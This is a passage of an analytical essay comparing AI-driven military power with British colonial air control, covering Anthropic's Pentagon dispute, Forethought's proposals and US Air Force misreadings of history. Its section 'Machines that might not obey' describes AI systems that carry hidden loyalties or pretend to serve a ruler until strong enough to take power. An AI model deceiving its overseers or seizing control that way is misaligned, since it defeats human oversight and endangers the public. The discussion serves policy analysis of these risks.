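Developers already have something to bargain with. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Talks on how the military could use its Claude models later failed. Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Colonial rulers relied on soldiers and informers for much the same work.

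The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law. One of the three judges dissented. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

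The dispute shows that a government can depend on a developer and may respond by looking for another, as colonial officials did with uncooperative chiefs. Governments have alternatives because several companies now sell models comparable to Claude.

It also shows a problem with Forethought's advice. Forethought recommends contracts that limit what governments may do with AI, and sees an advantage in the fact that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's product instead of changing the company's terms. Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single one can secretly control the weapons. But the more suppliers a government has, the less it loses when one of them refuses. Limits on use would therefore hold better if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if they were law.

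Individual engineers also have some power, because many now need access to the newest models for their work and could expose a plot. Forethought expects this protection to disappear if AI takes over AI research, which would leave a few executives or officials in control of the most powerful systems.

### Machines that might not obey

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would have to trust the machines. Forethought describes several ways they could fail. A developer could give them a hidden loyalty, which inspectors might miss. Hackers could seize many at once if the same software ran most of them. The AI could also have aims of its own and pretend to serve the ruler until it was strong enough to take power itself.

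Developers could also deliberately build refusal into AI systems. Forethought wants them to train these systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in a coup. Such systems might be safer than human soldiers, since nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. But Forethought admits that the rules are hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis each side may claim that the law supports it. Generals may also not want weapons that can refuse orders.

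Copies of one model would also tend to obey or refuse together. In 1857 Britain could use loyal Indian regiments against the mutineers, but an army that ran on a single model might never split like that. Training that worked would make a mutiny much less likely, but if it failed, the ruler would find a mutiny much harder to survive.

### The US Air Force and air control

Military planners have misused colonial history before, so this comparison needs care. In 1948, Colonel Raymond Sleeper of the US Air Force began studying British air control as a way of dealing with the Soviet Union. According to Corum, Sleeper's "Project Control" grew from sixteen people to more than a hundred by 1953. Sleeper listed air superiority, detailed intelligence and clear objectives among the reasons air control had worked, but left out the levies and infantry who had held the ground in Iraq. One team proposed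 using the method to deter China and defeat the communists in Indochina. The Pentagon showed little interest and shelved the project.

Interest in air control returned when it suited the air force. In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel David Dean presented it as a cheap and humane way to avoid sending American troops to small wars, and accepted the RAF's claims from the 1920s without much question. In 1995 the analyst Carl Builder asked whether air and space power alone could do much of the policing the United States had taken on after the Cold War.

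Parsons, an air force captain, objected that Britain had wanted only temporary quiet, which bombing could often provide, while the United States wanted lasting settlements. He compared air control with a 1993 proposal by the Clinton administration to bomb Bosnian Serb forces without sending ground troops, and predicted that the war in Bosnia could not end without soldiers on the ground. NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, but Croatian and Bosnian government armies were advancing at the same time, and about 60,000 NATO-led troops then enforced the peace.

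Gray (2011), in *RAF Air Policing over Iraq*, writes that the RAF had mostly argued for putting airmen in command, and that later enthusiasts turned this into a claim that aircraft could do the job alone. He also criticises opponents of air power for singling out the RAF's brutality and ignoring the artillery, which often did more damage. Gray, himself a retired air commodore, advises people who borrow from the period to ask why its witnesses wrote what they did, and why they themselves want a precedent. The RAF wanted to survive as a separate service, and its American admirers wanted a larger role for their own service. Companies that sell military AI have a similar interest in counting the soldiers it replaces and omitting the people it still needs.
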